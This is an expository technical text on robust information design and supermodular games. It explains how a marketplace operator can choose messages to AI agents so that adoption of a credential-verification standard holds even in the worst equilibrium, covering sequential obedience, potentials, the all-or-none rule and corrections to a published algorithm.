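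An operator that trusted risk dominance would always recommend adoption in H and would recommend it slightly less than 68.4 percent of the time in L, since the same average falls to zero at 68.4 percent. This policy is worth about 8.05. Robust design can secure practically the same value even in the worst equilibrium, but only with carefully constructed private messages.

One reason to plan for the worst equilibrium is that everybody starts as a non-adopter. Morris and colleagues cite an argument by Cooper (1994) that people treat what they did before as the default and abandon it only when keeping it is no longer reasonable. On a marketplace where no agent yet uses the protocol, this behavior leads to the equilibrium with the fewest adopters.

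The optimistic policy also risks losing much more than it can gain. In the example, it yields 0.95 more than the robust policy if agents play the operator's favourite equilibrium, and 8.05 less if they play the worst. If these are the only two possibilities, the operator should choose the optimistic policy only if it is at least 89 percent sure that agents will play its favourite. The required confidence may be higher, because businesses that have watched one launch fail have good reason to doubt the next.

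The agents may not trust one another either. They belong to different parties, some of them competitors, and may run on models whose behaviour the others can't inspect. Under the 95 percent policy, an agent gains by adopting only if it thinks each of the others is at least 92 percent likely to adopt. If the operator always recommends adoption, any doubt that the others will adopt makes adopting a losing choice.

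The agents also have little reason to aim for the equilibrium that the operator prefers. An optimistic designer adds recommendations to adopt in unfavourable states until some agent is indifferent. In the running example, all three agents end up indifferent, and they earn an average of zero whether they all adopt or all stay out (leaving aside any benefit they get from other agents' adoption). Morris and colleagues mention contracting problems, studied by Segal (2003), in which the smallest equilibrium is the efficient one for the players, so they might choose it on purpose.

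The main objection to planning for the worst is that it can ignore adoption that would have happened anyway. In the earlier case with no uncertainty, all three agents would earn 0.5 by adopting together, and businesses that can talk to each other may well coordinate to do so. But the worst equilibrium in that case has no adopters, whatever the operator says. An operator that looked only at that equilibrium might abandon the standard, or pay for adoption it could have had for free. Even where robust design works, it can fall well short of the optimistic prediction. In the two-investor example, it can secure only about 1.5 investments, compared with a prediction of 1.9.

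Pessimism is therefore easiest to justify when a policy leaves agents close to indifferent, as optimistic design tends to do. It is harder to justify when all the agents would clearly gain by moving together and have some way to coordinate. Experiments can show which equilibrium people or AI agents tend to play, but an operator launching a new standard can rarely be sure that its own agents will behave the same way.

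### Securing a guarantee before following a best guess

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a two-step rule that lets a sender, here the operator, use its best guess without relying on it entirely. The sender first finds each policy's worst-case payoff and keeps only the policies for which that payoff is highest. Among these, it picks the one that does best under its *conjecture*, its own view of what the receivers know and how they will play.

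Dworczak and Pavan imagine an opponent, called nature, that chooses how the receivers play and can also give them extra information after seeing the sender's message. This worst case is harsher than the worst equilibrium of robust design, in which agents know only the prior and what the operator tells them.

A new version of the prosecutor and judge example illustrates the rule. The defendant is innocent with probability ½, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability ¼ and guilty of a felony with probability ¼. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least two-thirds likely. She gives a convicted defendant the maximum sentence if she thinks a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. The prosecutor wants to maximise the average sentence. If he is the judge's only source of information, he does best to report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. The judge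 then convicts 75 percent of defendants and gives them all the maximum sentence.

A hostile witness can ruin this plan by occasionally confirming that a defendant committed a felony. Whenever the witness stays silent, the judge becomes slightly less confident of guilt, so her belief drops from exactly two-thirds to below the threshold and she acquits. The witness can make the confirmations arbitrarily rare, so the prosecutor's plan guarantees him nothing.

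Revealing everything guarantees the prosecutor the maximum sentence for felonies and the minimum for misdemeanours. But he can do better at no risk by revealing whether the defendant is innocent, but not which crime a guilty defendant committed. At worst, a witness then reveals the crime, and the prosecutor gets the same sentences as under full disclosure. If no witness appears, every guilty defendant gets the maximum.

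Extra information can do the same damage on the marketplace. Suppose the operator publicly recommends adoption always in H and 39 percent of the time in L. After a recommendation, a lone adopter expects a small gain, so everyone adopts even in the worst equilibrium. The policy is worth 7.17 to the operator. Now suppose a security firm publicly confirms 3 percent of the cases in which impersonation is common. When it confirms nothing, the agents become slightly less confident that the state is H, and a lone adopter expects a small loss. In the worst equilibrium, agents then adopt only after a confirmation, and the operator's value falls to ½ × 0.03 × 12 = 0.18.

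Any public policy that leaves agents unsure of the state is open to this kind of damage. Dworczak and Pavan show that with only two states, their rule then requires full disclosure, which gives the operator 6. This is less than the 8.05 from robust design, partly because nature can add information and partly because they allow the sender only public messages.

Dworczak and Pavan show that, under mild conditions, a sender who takes a weighted average of the worst-case and conjectured payoffs will choose the same policies as a sender who gives the guarantee absolute priority, once the weight on the worst case is high enough. If the operator conjectures that agents will play its favourite equilibrium, always recommending adoption is worth 9 under the conjecture and 0 in the worst case, while full disclosure is worth 6 in both. Full disclosure is then the best public policy once the worst case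 has a weight of more than one-third.

With more states, the conjecture can matter even if the guarantee comes first. Add a middle state M to the example, in which an agent gains −1, −0.25 or 0.5 from adopting when none, one or both of the others adopt, so adopting is worthwhile only if both do. Let the three states be equally likely, and let full adoption in M be worth 9 to the operator. The operator can guarantee itself 12 ÷ 3 = 4, all of it from H, but only by always revealing H. It can guarantee itself nothing in the other two states, so it can be optimistic there without lowering the guarantee. It can recommend adoption always in M and five-ninths of the time in L, the most that agents would follow if they expected one another to adopt. If they do, this policy is worth about 8.1, compared with 7 for revealing all three states, and the guarantee is still 4. Dworczak and Pavan find a similar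 pattern in a model of attacks on a political regime. The sender must reveal when the regime is strong enough to survive any attack, but doesn't have to fully distinguish a regime that is certain to fall from one that falls only if enough people attack it.

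## Testing a recommendation against the worst equilibrium

A designer who considers only a policy's best equilibrium can rely on plain recommendations, but other designers can lose by doing so. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) studies designers who take account of all the equilibria a policy allows. He proves that only the first kind of designer can restrict itself to obedient recommendations in every game with an unknown state.

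His proof uses a game in which each of two agents has a target action and one other action. A coin toss makes one of them the leader, who earns 0 from its target and −1 from the other action, whatever the follower does. The follower mainly wants to match the leader. It earns 0 if both choose their targets, 1 if both choose the other action, and −1 or −2 if they differ. If the designer only recommends the targets, neither agent knows its role. Each then expects 0 if it matches the other agent and −1 if it doesn't, so it is also an equilibrium for both to ignore the recommendation. If the designer also tells the agents their roles, the leader chooses its target, so the follower does too, and this is the only equilibrium.

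Morris and colleagues show that an operator planning for the worst equilibrium can judge an outcome without searching through every possible set of messages. It can instead look at which agents adopt in each state and consider an order in which they might have come to adopt.

### Sequential obedience

The new test works with sequences of adopters. With three agents there are 16 of them: the empty sequence, three with one agent, six with two and six with three. Suppose the operator assigns a probability to every combination of a state and a sequence. The assignment satisfies *sequential obedience* if, for every agent that ever appears in a sequence,

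Σ P(state, sequence) × gain from adopting if only the agents earlier in the sequence adopt > 0,

where the sum runs over all the states and all the sequences that include this agent. In words, the operator must be able to put the agents in a random order so that each gains on average by adopting, even if only those before it adopt. The order may depend on the state. An outcome passes the test if at least one way of ordering its adopters does.

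Ordinary obedience measures the gain from adopting when everyone who receives a recommendation to adopt does so, while sequential obedience measures it when only some of them do. Under complementarity, having fewer adopters can only lower that gain.

In the running example, suppose the operator always recommends adoption to all three agents in H, does so 68 percent of the time in L, and puts the agents in a random order. Each agent is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its average gain is (0.4 + 0.65 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.65 in H and (−1 − 0.95 − 0.9) ÷ 3 = −0.95 in L. The sum is ½ × 0.65 − ½ × 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.002, which is just enough.

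At 69 percent the sum is negative in any order, because the three agents' gains always add up to 1.95 in H and −2.85 in L. An order that helps one agent therefore hurts another. The limit is 13/19, or about 68.4 percent. An operator using risk dominance would reach the same limit, because risk dominance and a random order both make every number of other adopters equally likely.

The order exists only in the calculation. All the agents receive their messages and choose at the same time, and Morris and colleagues point out that nothing in their problem physically happens in sequence. Farhadi and Chli instead describe the order as a staged rollout in which the operator invites some agents before others. This reading can mislead an operator, because the test averages over an agent's possible places in the order, and an agent that knows its place has little reason to rely on that average. Under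 the 68 percent policy, an agent that knew it came first would expect to lose about 0.17 by adopting, so it would refuse.

### Recommendations that fail

The earlier case with no uncertainty shows the difference between the two tests. Farhadi and Chli set *b* = 1, *λ* = 1.5 and *c* = 2, so adopting gains an agent −1, −0.25 or 0.5 when none, one or both of the others adopt. Suppose the operator recommends adoption to everyone and uses the order 1, 2, 3. Obedience holds, because each agent gains 0.5 if the other two follow their recommendations. But agent 1 has nobody before it, so under sequential obedience its gain is −1 and it refuses. Agents 2 and 3 then have no adopter before them either, so they also refuse.

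Shuffling the agents does not help, because their gains add up to −0.75 in any order, so at least one agent must lose on average. Recommending adoption to fewer agents is worse. The total is −1.25 for two adopters and −1 for one, so only the outcome in which nobody adopts passes the test.

Farhadi and Chli also test a policy for the two-state example. In L, the operator invites agent 1 and then agent 3 with probability 0.6, or agent 2 and then agent 3 with probability 0.4. In H, it always invites agent 3, then agent 1, then agent 2. Agent 3 has one agent before it in L, where its gain is −0.95, and none before it in H, where its gain is 0.4. Its sum is ½ × (−0.95) + ½ × 0.4 = −0.275, so the policy fails. Agents 1 and 2 pass, with sums of 0.025 and 0.25.

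Moving agent 3 to the end of the sequence in H, where it would gain 0.9, does not fix the policy, because the agent's sum would still be −0.025. Agent 3 would therefore decline even if it were certain that the others would follow their recommendations, so the policy also fails ordinary obedience. The example is useful practice in applying the test, but it does not show well what the test adds. A better illustration is a policy that recommends adoption to everyone always in H and 95 percent of the time in L. That policy is obedient, but with a random order each agent's sum is about −0.13, and no other order gives all three a positive sum.

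When agents differ, an outcome can pass or fail depending on the order chosen. In Morris and colleagues' example of two investors, the second has a slightly higher cost than the first. Suppose the designer wants both to invest all the time in the good state and half the time in the bad one.

| How often investor 1 comes first | Investor 1's sum | Investor 2's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.375 | −0.375 |
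| Two-thirds of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always | −0.75 | 0.75 |

With an even split, investor 2's sum is negative because its cost is higher, while investor 1's is positive. Putting investor 1 first more often raises investor 2's sum and lowers investor 1's. When investor 1 is first two-thirds of the time, both sums are exactly zero, and the designer can make them positive by recommending investment in the bad state slightly less than half the time. Both investors still take the same action in every state, and the designer treats them differently only in the hidden order.

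### What the test guarantees

An operator *secures* an outcome if the outcome occurs in the worst equilibrium of some information policy. In their central theorem, Morris and colleagues prove that every outcome an operator can secure is consistent with the prior, obedient and sequentially obedient. They also prove that an operator can secure any outcome with these properties if everyone adopts with positive probability in the first-mover state.

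No messages can secure an outcome that fails the test. If the outcome passes, a suitable policy exists, but it is usually not the plain recommendation. For example, if the operator publicly announces "adopt" always in H and 68 percent of the time in L, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody adopts. The proof of the second half of the theorem replaces the announcement with private messages, which let adoption spread from agents that are nearly sure of H to agents that are less sure.

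A short proof shows that sequential obedience is necessary and where the order comes from. It runs the procedure for finding the worst equilibrium on an arbitrary policy, starting with agents who plan never to adopt. This time, the agents revise their plans one at a time, in rotation, and each switches to adopting after every message for which adopting is strictly better.

Each message that leads to adoption has a round number, the round in which the agent switched its plan for that message. When the operator runs the policy, it draws a state and sends a message to each agent. The round numbers of these messages put the adopters in order, with no ties because only one agent revises its plan in each round. For example, if agent 2's message has round number 5, agent 3's has 9 and agent 1's doesn't lead to adoption, the sequence is 2, 3. Recording how often each sequence occurs in each state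 gives the kind of assignment that the test requires.

When an agent switched its plan for a message, it strictly gained on average, given the plans at that time. The agents that would adopt under those plans are the ones with lower round numbers, which come before it in the recorded sequence. Each of the agent's messages that leads to adoption therefore contributes a positive amount to its sum. Weighted by how often each message occurs, these contributions add up to a positive total, so the recorded sequences satisfy sequential obedience. Obedience and consistency also hold, because they hold in every equilibrium.

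This resembles the argument that an optimistic designer can replace all its messages with plain recommendations. Both arguments remove most of the messages' content, but this one preserves the order in which agents became ready to adopt.

Some published versions of the test, including Farhadi and Chli's, allow the sum to be zero. In the running example, this would let the operator recommend adoption in L exactly 13/19 of the time, for a value of about 8.05. The proof rules this out because every switch must make the agent strictly better off. Morris and colleagues prove that the outcomes that pass the weaker version and satisfy consistency and obedience are those that an operator can either secure or approach as closely as it likes. The operator can therefore get arbitrarily close to 8.05 but cannot reach it.

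An operator that always prefers more adoption can also skip the half of the obedience check that tests whether agents told "don't adopt" would comply. If an outcome passes the remaining checks but such an agent would rather adopt, the operator can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, another outcome with at least as much adoption.

A guarantee about the worst equilibrium does not determine what happens in the others. *Full Implementation in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) presents a reverse test, which starts with everyone adopting and lets agents drop out one by one. An outcome that passes both tests can be the only equilibrium outcome if there is a positive probability that everyone adopts in a first-mover state and a positive probability that nobody adopts in a state like L, where adopting is never worthwhile. Adding the reverse test does not reduce the value that an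 operator who prefers more adoption can achieve.

### Someone has to move first

If no agent gains by adopting alone in any state, no information policy can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody adopts. Whatever message an agent receives, its expected gain from adopting alone is an average of gains that are all zero or negative, so it stays out if it expects the others to.

An outcome can pass the ordering test and still have this problem. If *λ* rises from 1.5 to 2.4 in the case with no uncertainty, the gains become −1, 0.2 and 1.4. With a random order each agent gains 0.2 on average, so full adoption is sequentially obedient. But a lone adopter still loses 1 and there is no state to learn about, so the agents can ignore every message, and nobody adopts in the worst equilibrium.

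Suppose that state H from the running example occurs 1 percent of the time. An agent that is almost sure of H will adopt even if it expects to be the only one, and the operator can use this to get every agent to adopt in both states. The theorem holds however rare H is, although the operator may need more distinct messages when H is rarer.

The same 1 percent achieves very little if *λ* is 1.5. Whenever anyone adopts in the common state, the adopters' gains total at most −0.75, while in H they total at most 1.95. The agents' sums can all be positive only if their total is positive, so the operator can secure adoption in the common state in fewer than 0.01 × 1.95 ÷ 0.75 = 2.6 percent of cases. How far adoption can spread from a rare first-mover state therefore depends on the agents' gains in the common state.

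The theorem also requires everyone to adopt at least occasionally in the first-mover state. Morris and colleagues show why with an example that has two agents and three equally likely states. An agent that adopts loses 2 in the bad state and gains 1 in the good state, whatever the other does. In the middle state it loses 1 if it adopts alone and gains 2 if both adopt. Suppose the designer wants both to adopt in the middle state and neither to adopt in the other two. This outcome is obedient, and with a random order each agent gains on average. But an agent that adopts only in the middle state must be certain of that state whenever it adopts, so it knows it would lose 1 by adopting alone. Nobody adopting is therefore an equilibrium under any policy that could produce this outcome. The designer can avoid this problem by having both agents also adopt in the good state with a small probability.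 By making that probability small enough, it can get as close to the intended outcome as it likes.

Morris and colleagues show that the operator can replace the first-mover state, in which every agent gains by adopting alone, with a weaker condition. Some agent must gain by adopting alone in at least one state, another must gain in at least one state once the first has adopted, and so on until this chain includes everyone. The states can differ from one link to the next.

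On a marketplace, a payment agent might gain by verifying credentials when stolen accounts are common, even if no other agent adopts the standard. A seller's agent might never gain by adopting alone, but might gain when fake buyers are common and the payment agent already verifies credentials. A buyer's agent might then gain once both of the others have adopted. This completes the chain, even though no single state makes all three willing to adopt alone. If the outcome also passes the other tests, and all three adopt with positive probability in each state that the chain uses, the operator can secure that outcome or get as close to it as it likes.

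This condition is necessary if the operator wants everyone to adopt in even one state. If the chain broke after agents 1 and 2, agent 3 would not gain from joining them in any state. By complementarity, it would gain no more if fewer of them adopted, so the process that leads to the worst equilibrium would never reach agent 3. The operator can close such a break by paying an agent, but not by using information alone.

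### Where the test came from

The idea that a small doubt can spread through a group is much older than robust information design. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. If the game rewards a risky joint action, their computers exchange automatic confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. If it is the other game, the informed player plays safe. A player that has received nothing thinks this is quite likely, so it plays safe too. A player still waiting for its first confirmation suspects that the other has received nothing, so it also plays safe, and the same reasoning repeats for each further confirmation. However many confirmations arrive, neither player takes the risky action, although both would be willing to take it together if the game were common knowledge.

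van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found a similar effect when each player observes the payoffs with slight noise. In games with two players and two actions, as the noise vanishes, repeatedly ruling out choices that cannot pay leaves both players with the risk-dominant action. The spread that makes players cautious in the email game can also work in an operator's favour if the first doubt is about whether somebody will adopt regardless of what the others do.

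Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria can withstand any doubt of this kind. They call an equilibrium of a game with known payoffs robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the same has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. With two players and two actions, a risk-dominant equilibrium is robust. This explains why the designer in the two-investor example can recommend investment at most half the time in the bad state. If it did so more often, staying out would become risk dominant after a recommendation, and a small chance of meeting an investor sure of the good state would not be enough to rule it out.

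For more than two players, the ordering test replaces risk dominance. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, linked robustness to the existence of a *monotone potential*, a single function that limits how far gains can accumulate as players switch one after another. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, gives the equivalent condition in terms of orders. Except at borderline payoffs, the equilibrium in which nobody adopts is robust exactly when no random order of adopters passes the test. It is therefore robust in the three-agent case with *λ* = 1.5, but not with *λ* = 2.4. Oyama and Takahashi (2024) extended the link with monotone potentials to borderline payoffs, but only for the equilibria in which nobody adopts or everybody does.

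These authors studied games in which the players almost know the payoffs, and treated the remaining doubt as a disturbance. Morris and colleagues let a designer choose the players' information and allowed every state to have a substantial probability, which matches the operator's situation.

Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, ask the original question about small disturbances, but for a game in which the players are already unsure of the state. In their example, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely and neither player has any information about which one holds, so each expects ½ whatever they do, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Morris and Ui then add a rare third state, in which one player has a clear best action, and give the players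 private information like that in the email game. In the only remaining equilibrium, the players almost always choose the same action in the first state and different actions in the second, so each earns nearly 1, even though after almost anything a player observes, it still thinks the two original states are about equally likely.

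## Computing the best policy that passes the test

The ordering test lets an operator check any given outcome, but the operator still has to find the best one. Morris and colleagues reduce this search to a linear program, the same kind of problem that an optimistic designer solves. The robust program is larger because, as Whitmeyer proved, recommendations alone are not enough for a designer who plans for the worst equilibrium. The operator must also keep track of the order in which agents would adopt.

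### Why the program grows so fast

The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of a state and an ordered list of adopters. The operator chooses them to maximise

Σ P(state, list) × (operator's value if the agents on the list adopt in that state),

subject to two kinds of constraint. In each state, the probabilities must add up to the prior probability of that state. For each agent, the sum from the ordering test must be at least zero. This is the weaker version of the test, which the operator uses because a program with strict inequalities may have no best solution.

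The running example has 2 states and 16 lists, so the program has 32 unknowns and 5 constraints. The number of lists is about 2.7 times N factorial, where N is the number of agents. Five agents have 326 lists, ten have 9,864,101, and twenty have more than 6 billion billion. With ten agents and 100 states, the program has nearly a billion unknowns. The optimistic program, which needs only sets of adopters, has 102,400 unknowns.

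If a linear program has a best solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. With ten agents and 100 states, the best policy therefore needs at most 110 of the billion combinations of state and list, and the difficulty is finding which ones.

This difficulty disappears when the agents are identical. The operator can shuffle their places at random without changing its own value, and each agent then gets an equal share of the total gain. Only the number of agents that adopt in each state matters, so there are 4 unknowns per state in the running example and 11 with ten agents. When agents differ, the operator needs another way to get rid of the lists.

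### One function for everyone's gains

In any one state, we can start with no adopters, add agents one at a time, and sum each agent's gain when it joins. If the total for each set of adopters doesn't depend on the order in which they joined, the game has a *potential*, and the total is the potential of that set. When any agent switches its action, the potential changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss. In the running example, the potentials are as follows.

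| Potential | One adopter | Two adopters | Three adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| State L | −1 | −1.95 | −2.85 |
| State H | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

A game has a potential if agents affect one another equally. Suppose instead a seller's adoption raises a buyer's gain by 0.5, while the buyer's adoption raises the seller's gain by only 0.1. The sum of their gains, each counted when that agent joins, is then 0.4 higher if the seller joins first, so there is no potential. The operator can sometimes fix this by rescaling payoffs. Multiplying all of the seller's payoffs by 5 makes both effects 0.5 without changing the seller's choices. This works only if the ratio of the two effects is the same in every state. With more than two agents, a single set of multipliers must also work for every pair.

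Morris and colleagues prove that in a game with a potential, the operator can run the ordering test without any lists. The operator calculates the average potential if everyone follows its recommendations, and again if a group of agents ignores them and always stays out. The outcome passes if the first average is higher than the second for every possible group. For recommendations to adopt, ordinary obedience requires the same comparison, but only for groups of one agent.

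With ten agents and 100 states, the robust program then has the same 102,400 unknowns as the optimistic one, plus about a thousand comparisons. Ordinary software can handle that. But the number of sets still doubles with each extra agent, so thirty agents have over a billion sets in each state.

### When the best policy is all or none

Two further conditions let the operator ignore every set except the full one and the empty one. The first is that the potential is *convex*, which means that

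potential of a set of adopters ≤ (share of agents in the set) × (potential of full adoption)

in every state. In other words, the average gain per adopter, counted as they join, is never higher for a smaller group than for everyone together. With identical agents this follows from complementarity, since later adopters gain at least as much as earlier ones. In state L, for example, two adopters have a potential of −1.95, and two-thirds of −2.85 is −1.9.

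The second condition is that the operator's value is convex in the same sense, so adoption by a third of the agents brings at most a third of the full value. Morris and colleagues require this only for sets of agents with a higher potential than full adoption. The running example meets the condition for every set.

Under these conditions, their second main theorem shows that some optimal policy recommends adoption either to all agents or to none. The operator constructs it as follows:

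1. Recommend adoption to everyone in each state where full adoption has a potential of zero or more.
2. Rank the other states by how much potential full adoption loses per unit of value to the operator, starting with the smallest loss.
3. Add these states in that order until the average potential falls to zero. The last state added usually fits only part of the time.

If the average potential is still positive after the operator has added every state, it recommends adoption always.

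The proof replaces partial adoption with a lottery. Suppose the operator planned to have two of the three agents adopt in L, for a value of 3.27 and a potential of −1.95. It could instead have all three adopt two-thirds of the time and none adopt otherwise, which raises the average value to 4 and the average potential to −1.9. In states where full adoption has a higher potential than partial adoption, the operator can switch to full adoption. Once every recommendation has either all agents adopt or none, convexity also reduces the ordering test to checking that the average potential is not negative.

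What remains resembles the prosecutor's problem, with the potential in place of the judge's payoff. States with positive potential provide a surplus, and the operator spends it on states with negative potential. In the running example, full adoption in H provides 1.95 and full adoption in L costs 2.85. If the operator recommends adoption in L with probability *p*, the average potential reaches zero when

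½ × 1.95 − ½ × *p* × 2.85 = 0,

so *p* = 0.684, the same limit that the ordering test gave. The operator's value can therefore approach ½ × 12 + ½ × 0.684 × 6 = 8.05, about two-thirds of the way from 6 for full disclosure to 9 for full adoption in both states.

This answer does not depend on the number of agents. With identical agents and the example's formula, the potential of full adoption is N × (*b* − *c* + *λ*/2), and N cancels out of the calculation. An operator with three thousand such agents would also recommend adoption in L 68.4 percent of the time.

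The formula also helps classify states quickly, because a state provides a surplus only if *b* + *λ*/2 exceeds *c*. This condition is stricter than requiring that the agents gain by adopting together. In the middle state M of the earlier three-state example, every agent gains if all three adopt, but full adoption has a potential of −1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = −0.75.

H, M and L are equally likely, and full adoption is worth 12 in H, 9 in M and 6 in L. Per unit of value, full adoption loses 0.75 ÷ 9 = 0.083 of potential in M and 2.85 ÷ 6 = 0.475 in L, so the operator chooses adoption in M first. This uses 0.75 of the 1.95 that H provides, and the remaining 1.2 is enough for adoption in L 42 percent of the time. The policy is worth about 7.84, compared with 4 for revealing all three states.

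The ranking depends on the operator's values, so it can work against the agents. If full adoption in L were worth 40 to the operator, L would lose only 0.071 per unit and would rank ahead of M. The operator would then recommend adoption in L 68.4 percent of the time and never in M, even though adopting together benefits the agents in M and harms them in L (again ignoring any benefit they get from other agents' adoption).

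All-or-none recommendations may also not be best if the operator cares most about its first few adopters. A few agents that check credentials and report impostors might protect most of a marketplace, for example. Suppose the operator's value is the full value times the square root of the share of agents that adopt, so one adopter gives 58 percent of the full value and two give 82 percent. Its best policy in the two-state example is to recommend adoption to everyone in H and to two randomly chosen agents in L. The potentials are 1.95 in H and −1.95 in L, which average to zero. This policy is worth 8.45, compared with 8.05 for the best all-or-none policy.

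### Agents with unequal costs

Morris and colleagues' result that all agents should receive the same recommendation is more surprising when the agents differ than when they are identical. In their example, two investors have costs of 7 and 8. The potentials in that example are as follows.

| Potential | Only investor 1 invests | Only investor 2 invests | Both invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state | −7 | −8 | −12 |
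| Good state | 2 | 1 | 6 |

An optimistic designer could start by recommending that both investors always invest in the good state and invest 80 percent of the time in the bad one, for an average of 1.8 investments. Investor 2 is then indifferent, but investor 1, whose cost is lower, still gains by enough that the designer can tell it to invest in the remaining bad cases too. This raises the predicted average to 1.9. Investor 1 invests more often under the optimistic optimum because each investor has its own obedience constraint, and investor 2's binds first.

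Full investment adds 6 units of potential to a common surplus in the good state and uses up 12 in the bad state. A robust designer can therefore recommend it half the time in the bad state, for an average of just under 1.5 investments. Telling investor 1 to invest alone in the bad state would use up 7 units for one investment, compared with 6 per investment when both invest.

This reasoning fails if the investors are too unequal. In this game, Morris and colleagues' convexity condition requires their costs to differ by no more than 3, the amount each investor gains when the other invests. If investor 1's cost falls to 4, the gap becomes 4, and the potential of full investment is 9 in the good state and −9 in the bad one. These average to zero, so the all-or-none rule would have both investors always invest. But even when investor 1 invests, investor 2 gains 4 in the good state and loses 5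 in the bad one, so it would refuse because it would lose 0.5 on average.

The best policy is then the lopsided one that failed before. Investor 1 now gains 0.5 on average by investing alone with no information, so it always invests. The designer recommends that investor 2 invest every time in the good state and just under 80 percent of the time in the bad one, and investor 2 follows the recommendation because it knows investor 1 will invest. The designer secures almost 1.9 investments on average, so greater inequality has made the optimistic prediction achievable.

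The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and small differences in cost can violate it harmlessly. In state L of the running example, where *λ* is only 0.1, convexity requires the lowest cost to be within 0.05 of the average. Costs of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 violate this, yet the all-or-none policy still passes the test and remains the best available, at 8.05. With costs of 1.8, 2 and 2.2, the rule gives the same 68.4 percent, since the total cost is unchanged, but the policy fails because agent 3 would lose about 0.03 on average even if it always came last. The policy starts to fail when the outer costs are about 0.17 away from the middle one.

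An operator can therefore apply the rule first and check its answer afterwards. If agents differ only in cost, the check is short. The policy passes the test exactly when its average potential is at least as high with all agents following their recommendations as with only the lowest-cost agent following, only the two lowest-cost agents, and so on up to all but the highest-cost agent. Even if the policy passes, a lopsided one might still do better.

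If the policy fails, the operator can go back to the program over sets of adopters. This program has to solve for all agents together because they affect one another; otherwise, a designer sending private messages could persuade each one separately. The operator can shrink the program by grouping agents with the same payoffs into types and tracking only how many of each type adopt. With thirty agents in three types of ten, each state has 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible combinations of counts, compared with over a billion sets. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (2024) uses a small number of types in the same way for optimistic design.

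### The rule as an algorithm

Farhadi and Chli turn the theorem into a short algorithm. They score each state by dividing the potential of full adoption by the operator's value for it. State H scores 0.1625 and state L scores −0.475. The operator sorts the states by score and works down from the highest until the surplus runs out. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states times its logarithm. It does not grow with the number of agents, because a formula gives the potential of full adoption directly.

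This threshold rule is already part of Morris and colleagues' theorem, although Farhadi and Chli describe it as an extension of that work. Their contribution is the algorithmic form and two numerical studies.

The published algorithm needs two corrections before it can be programmed. First, the inequality in its third step is reversed. That step defines the threshold state as the one where the states ranked above it have a total potential, weighted by each state's probability, of zero or less, and including the threshold state makes the total positive. In Farhadi and Chli's own example, the threshold is then H, because nothing ranks above H and including it raises the total from 0 to 0.975. The next step sets the probability of recommending adoption in H to zero, so the operator never recommends adoption. The total should be zero or more above the threshold state and negative once that state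 is included, which makes L the threshold and gives the 0.684 that they report. Second, the algorithm needs a separate case for when the total stays positive with every state included.

Farhadi and Chli's method can also fail when agents differ. It gives every order of the agents equal probability, which is correct for identical agents like those in both their studies. They state their theorem for any game with a convex potential, but the two-investor game is a counterexample. Its potential is convex, and the policy still fails the test when the two orders are equally likely.

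The two papers also define the threshold probability *p*\* differently. Farhadi and Chli's 0.684 is the probability of recommending adoption when the state is L. Morris and colleagues' figure of ¼ for the two investors is the probability that the state is bad and both invest, so they both invest in half of the bad cases.

### Checking the technology study

Farhadi and Chli's first study is the three-agent example. The second is the technology-adoption case, with ten agents and 100 levels of ecosystem readiness. As readiness rises, *b* increases from 0.5 to 2, *λ* from 0.1 to 0.8, and the operator's value for full adoption from 6 to 12. They report that, at a cost of 2, the robust policy always recommends adoption when readiness is above 0.56 and does so 24 percent of the time when it is exactly 0.56.

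The rule gives these figures if all levels are equally likely, *b* = 0.5 + 1.5 × readiness, and *λ* = 0.1 + 0.7 × readiness. But adopting alone never brings a gain at this cost, so the first-mover state that Farhadi and Chli assume does not exist. If the operator's value also rises linearly, the rule puts the policy's value at about 4.7, but the policy secures 0. Farhadi and Chli criticise optimistic design for the same failure.

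The example works at a slightly lower cost of 1.9. An agent then gains by adopting alone whenever readiness exceeds about 0.93, so the top seven levels are first-mover states. The rule recommends adoption whenever readiness is at least 0.46, and 5 percent of the time when it is 0.45. The operator can get arbitrarily close to this policy's full value of about 5.7, even in the worst equilibrium.

The same calculation changes Farhadi and Chli's comparison across costs. They report that all policies lead to universal adoption at costs up to about 1.5, and that between 1.5 and 2.95 the optimistic policy collapses while the robust one succeeds. But the optimistic policy becomes vulnerable at a lower cost, about 1.26, which is the average benefit to a lone adopter with no information about readiness. Above that cost, recommending adoption to everyone leaves an equilibrium in which nobody adopts.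 At a cost of 2 or more, no choice of information policy secures any adoption, and above 2.8 adopting is never worthwhile even if everyone does it. On these parameters, robust design therefore beats plain recommendations at costs between about 1.26 and 2. This is still a wide range, but it comes from equilibrium calculations rather than observations of agents' choices.

### Allowing for errors in the estimates

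The running example is also sensitive to the cost of adopting. If the true cost is 2.05 instead of 2, the potential of full adoption falls to 1.8 in H and −3 in L. The highest probability of recommending adoption in L that passes the test is then 60 percent, so a policy that recommends it there 68 percent of the time would fail.

The operator can protect itself by computing the policy, and the messages that carry it out, for the highest cost it considers plausible. If the true cost is lower, every agent gains more from adopting, and by complementarity the worst equilibrium has at least as many adopters as planned. The table shows how much the operator loses by being this cautious.

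| Highest cost planned for | How often to recommend adoption in L | Operator's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 68.4% | 8.05 |
| 2.05 | 60.0% | 7.80 |
| 2.10 | 52.4% | 7.57 |
| 2.20 | 39.1% | 7.17 |
| 2.30 | 28.0% | 6.84 |

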